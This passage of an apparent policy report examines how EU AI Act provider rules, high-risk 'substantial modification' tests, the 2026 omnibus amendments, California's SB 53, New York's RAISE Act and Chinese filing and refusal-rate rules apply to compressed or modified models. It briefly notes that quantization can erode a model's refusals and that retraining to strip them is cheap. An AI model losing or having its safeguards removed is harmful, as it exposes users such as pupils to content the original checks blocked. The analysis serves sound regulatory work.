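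None of these rules requires a safety test. If the homework company retrained its 8-billion-weight model heavily enough to become a provider, it would have to describe the new training data, but it wouldn't have to check whether the model still refused harmful requests.

The duties are much heavier if the parent model has systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too, so the new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But a company that only compresses such a model wouldn't normally become its provider.

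A different rule applies when the original provider makes the changes. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions quantization, distillation and merging as techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. If Meta compresses its own model to 4 bits, the result is legally the same model.

This doesn't exempt the provider from checking the new version. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue assessing the risks. But if a volunteer makes exactly the same file, there may be no one with a duty to assess it, because the volunteer is below the threshold and the original provider's continuing duties cover changes made by the provider or on its behalf.

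### Is computing power a good test?

The best argument for the one-third rule is that it spares many small developers from duties designed for large ones. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the high threshold lets most developers adapt existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". Anyone who makes a 4-bit file can be confident of falling below the threshold without hiring a lawyer or running an evaluation. Because the threshold is relative, it also avoids treating people who modify small models more leniently than those who make similar changes to large ones.

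The rule makes most sense as a way to catch large gains in capability. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model enough that the original provider couldn't have foreseen the new risks. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Even for capability, though, computing power is an imperfect guide. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much more capable while staying far below the one-third threshold.

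The rule is even less useful for detecting damaged safeguards. Kadadekar's tests showed that compression alone can remove most of a model's refusals. Retraining a model specifically to remove its refusals also takes far less than a third of the original compute.

The guidelines' one-third computing threshold is only an indicator, and the underlying criterion includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who stripped the safeguards from a very powerful model had become its provider, even if they used hardly any computing power. But in its published answers, the Commission presents the threshold more firmly, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

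### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a better test for high-risk systems, because the test depends on what a change does rather than how much computing it takes. These systems include safety components in some regulated products, and AI used for certain purposes in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. They probably include an app that schools use to grade pupils, but not one that explains fractions.

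Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

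Suppose a company tests a grading app with a 16-bit model, then switches to a 4-bit copy to save money. If the copy grades less accurately for pupils writing in a second language, the change could be substantial. Unless its original assessment covered both versions, the company has to compare them to find out, because it can't tell from the file size or the number of operations.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows how hard it can be to make the distinction. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. In the paper's main example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

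| Change to the system | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Also ranks staff for promotion, using performance and attendance data, and analyses candidates' videos | Probably, unless the first assessment covered it |
| Ranks applicants for every job at the company | Unclear |
| Retrained on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear |
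| Vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version | Depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

Using a compressed copy is most similar to replacing the underlying model. CERRE suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can affect compliance, including fine-tuning, distillation, unlearning, new system prompts and altered filters. It doesn't mention quantization, but its proposed criteria would cover a compressed copy if compression significantly affected performance, bias or robustness.

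A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights. CERRE gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for filtering job applicants. The new purpose alone brings the tool under the high-risk rules.

### Changes that add up or spread

Testing only the changed part of a system may not be enough. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards. The second system sets its alarms partly by the first one's scores. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but nobody has tested the alarms with the new scores, and they may now work less well. Compressing a model could cause the same problem wherever another program relies on its output.

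EU product guidance lets companies avoid repeating tests on aspects of a product that a change doesn't affect. A company that rewrites an app's menu can reasonably use this to skip new tests of the model. Skipping them would be harder to justify after quantization, which alters almost every weight, because researchers can't yet predict which behaviours a particular 4-bit file will preserve.

A provider can also reduce later work by covering planned changes in its first assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, the AI Act says that changes planned and documented in that assessment don't count as substantial. As with the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, the provider has to set the limits in advance. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, which affects how much reassessment other companies have to do later.

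Small updates could still add up to a large change. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of their combined effect, though it worries about the extra burden. It wants routine updates to stay outside the rules so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in how strict the rules are, were among the members that supported or gave input to the paper's series. But the concern about discouraging improvements is reasonable, since a company that needed a full assessment for every update might leave a known fault in place.

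### What changed in 2026?

Amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They postpone most duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A system on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't specify whether switching to a compressed model counts as a significant design change. If the switch does count, a company could have a reason to keep an older model in use to avoid a full assessment, even if a newer one would be safer.

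The amendments also require original providers to give modifiers more help with testing. When another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by modifying it, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failures and supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance. Where relevant, it must also give the new provider technical access for testing.

The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that others mustn't turn its system into a high-risk one. But a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system has a related duty with no such exception. It must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and other help it will give. The European Parliament and Council added AI models to this rule by name. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

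Read literally, the rule might require the developer of an open-weight model to have an agreement with every company that uses the model in a high-risk product, including companies the developer has never heard of. It might even apply to a volunteer who supplied a compressed copy. It isn't clear how this would work for files that anyone can download.

A new ban comes closer to regulating the loss of safeguards directly. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Even a provider that did not intend its system for this purpose can breach the ban if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards.

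Suppose a company builds an image app with a compressed model that no longer reliably refuses these requests. The company could breach the ban however little computing the compression took, so it would have good reason to test the finished app even if the original model had passed its tests.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the same developer. The developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model that large or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a compressed version that refuses less often would qualify.

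The law mostly doesn't cover people who modify someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that downloads a very large open-weight model and compresses it doesn't have to publish a report.

By contrast, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered both frontier models and models distilled from them at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it along the lines of California's law, so the June wording is not a reliable guide to which distilled models the act now covers.

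China regulates public-facing services more directly. A company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. A company whose app directly calls a model that another company has filed can instead use a simpler local registration, but it must display the original model's name and filing number. In effect, the app can rely partly on the original model's approval. A company that retrains the model may need its own filing because it is no longer calling the approved version.

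China has also set minimum results for refusals. Under a technical document that its cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. These limits are absolute, so a modified model can't pass merely by matching a parent model that performs poorly. But the questions to refuse include political topics that the government wants to control, so a high score only partly measures safety.

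### Which modifiers should the law cover?

Williams and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally cover modifiers only if two conditions hold. The modifier must have raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or be sufficiently likely to have done so. Regulating the modifier must also reduce the risk meaningfully, beyond what rules for the original developer achieve. They suggest three questions for finding these cases:

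1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Did the modifier significantly alter its safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly?
3. If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

A modifier would be covered if the answers to the first question and at least one of the other two were yes. The modifier would then have to register with a regulator, describe the change and explain what the model is for. It would also have to show either that the change didn't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that the modifier had reduced the risk in another way, for example by adding safeguards or restricting who could use the model.

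For the third question, warning signs could include a caution from the original developer, a large improvement in a dangerous area, or heavy use of computing power. Williams and colleagues suggest that the computing threshold might start at 10% of the amount that brings an original model under the rules. If that amount were 10²⁵ operations, the modifier's threshold would be 10²⁴. Compression uses far too little computing power to reach that threshold, but computing power is only one of several warning signs in their scheme.

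This test is better than the one-third rule because it would clearly cover someone who deliberately removed a powerful model's refusals. It works less well for accidental changes. A volunteer who compresses a powerful model and never checks its refusals hasn't knowingly altered the safeguards and may have no reason to suspect a problem. As with Meta's licence, a modifier who tests the model could have more duties than one who doesn't. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating the use of a known risky method as a reason to test, or by requiring a short comparison for any compressed version of a covered model.

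The homework app's file would fail the first question because its parent model is too small. Excluding it is sensible if the aim is to prevent large-scale attacks, but it leaves other laws and the company to protect pupils.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, then watching for harm from modified models, rather than imposing the scheme immediately. They found surprisingly few confirmed cases of such harm, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. This shortage supports a cautious start, but it would be more reassuring if investigators routinely recorded which version of a model was involved.

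### Who should run the tests?

The original developer is best placed to write the tests because it already has the prompts, the parent model's answers and people who know how to judge them. Williams and colleagues would require developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and leave a safety buffer for them. Compression is one of the easiest modifications to predict, since most volunteers who compress models use a few standard formats. A developer could test a typical 4-bit file in each format before release, but these tests wouldn't cover every copy because two files with the same label can behave differently.

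The person who modifies a model knows what changed and can compare the two versions before anyone else uses the new one. But many modifiers are hobbyists, and some may be outside the EU's rules, which apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Williams and colleagues warn that high compliance costs could keep small companies out of the market, or lead them to ignore the rules if they think enforcement is unlikely.

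Hosting sites can see which derivatives are popular and could test those first. When a developer uploads a model to someone else's site, the European Commission treats the developer, not the site, as the provider. A duty for sites to test popular files would therefore have to come from a new rule or a voluntary commitment. A large site could afford the testing more easily than most volunteers could.

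Only the company that deploys the model is certain to know the final combination of file, software, instructions and users. This supports Ferrara's call for evaluators to name and test the configuration people use. For the homework app, neither the developer nor the volunteer could have tested the company's instructions, and a hosting site wouldn't know that most of the users were children.

The cost to the company depends mainly on how much the law requires. A short comparison takes little more than staff time, but a formal assessment may require lawyers and outside experts. Regulators could reduce these costs by letting the company reuse the developer's prompts and reference answers and add new tests only for its own configuration. Otherwise, a small company would have to build its own tests before it could find out whether the 4-bit file was any worse than the original.
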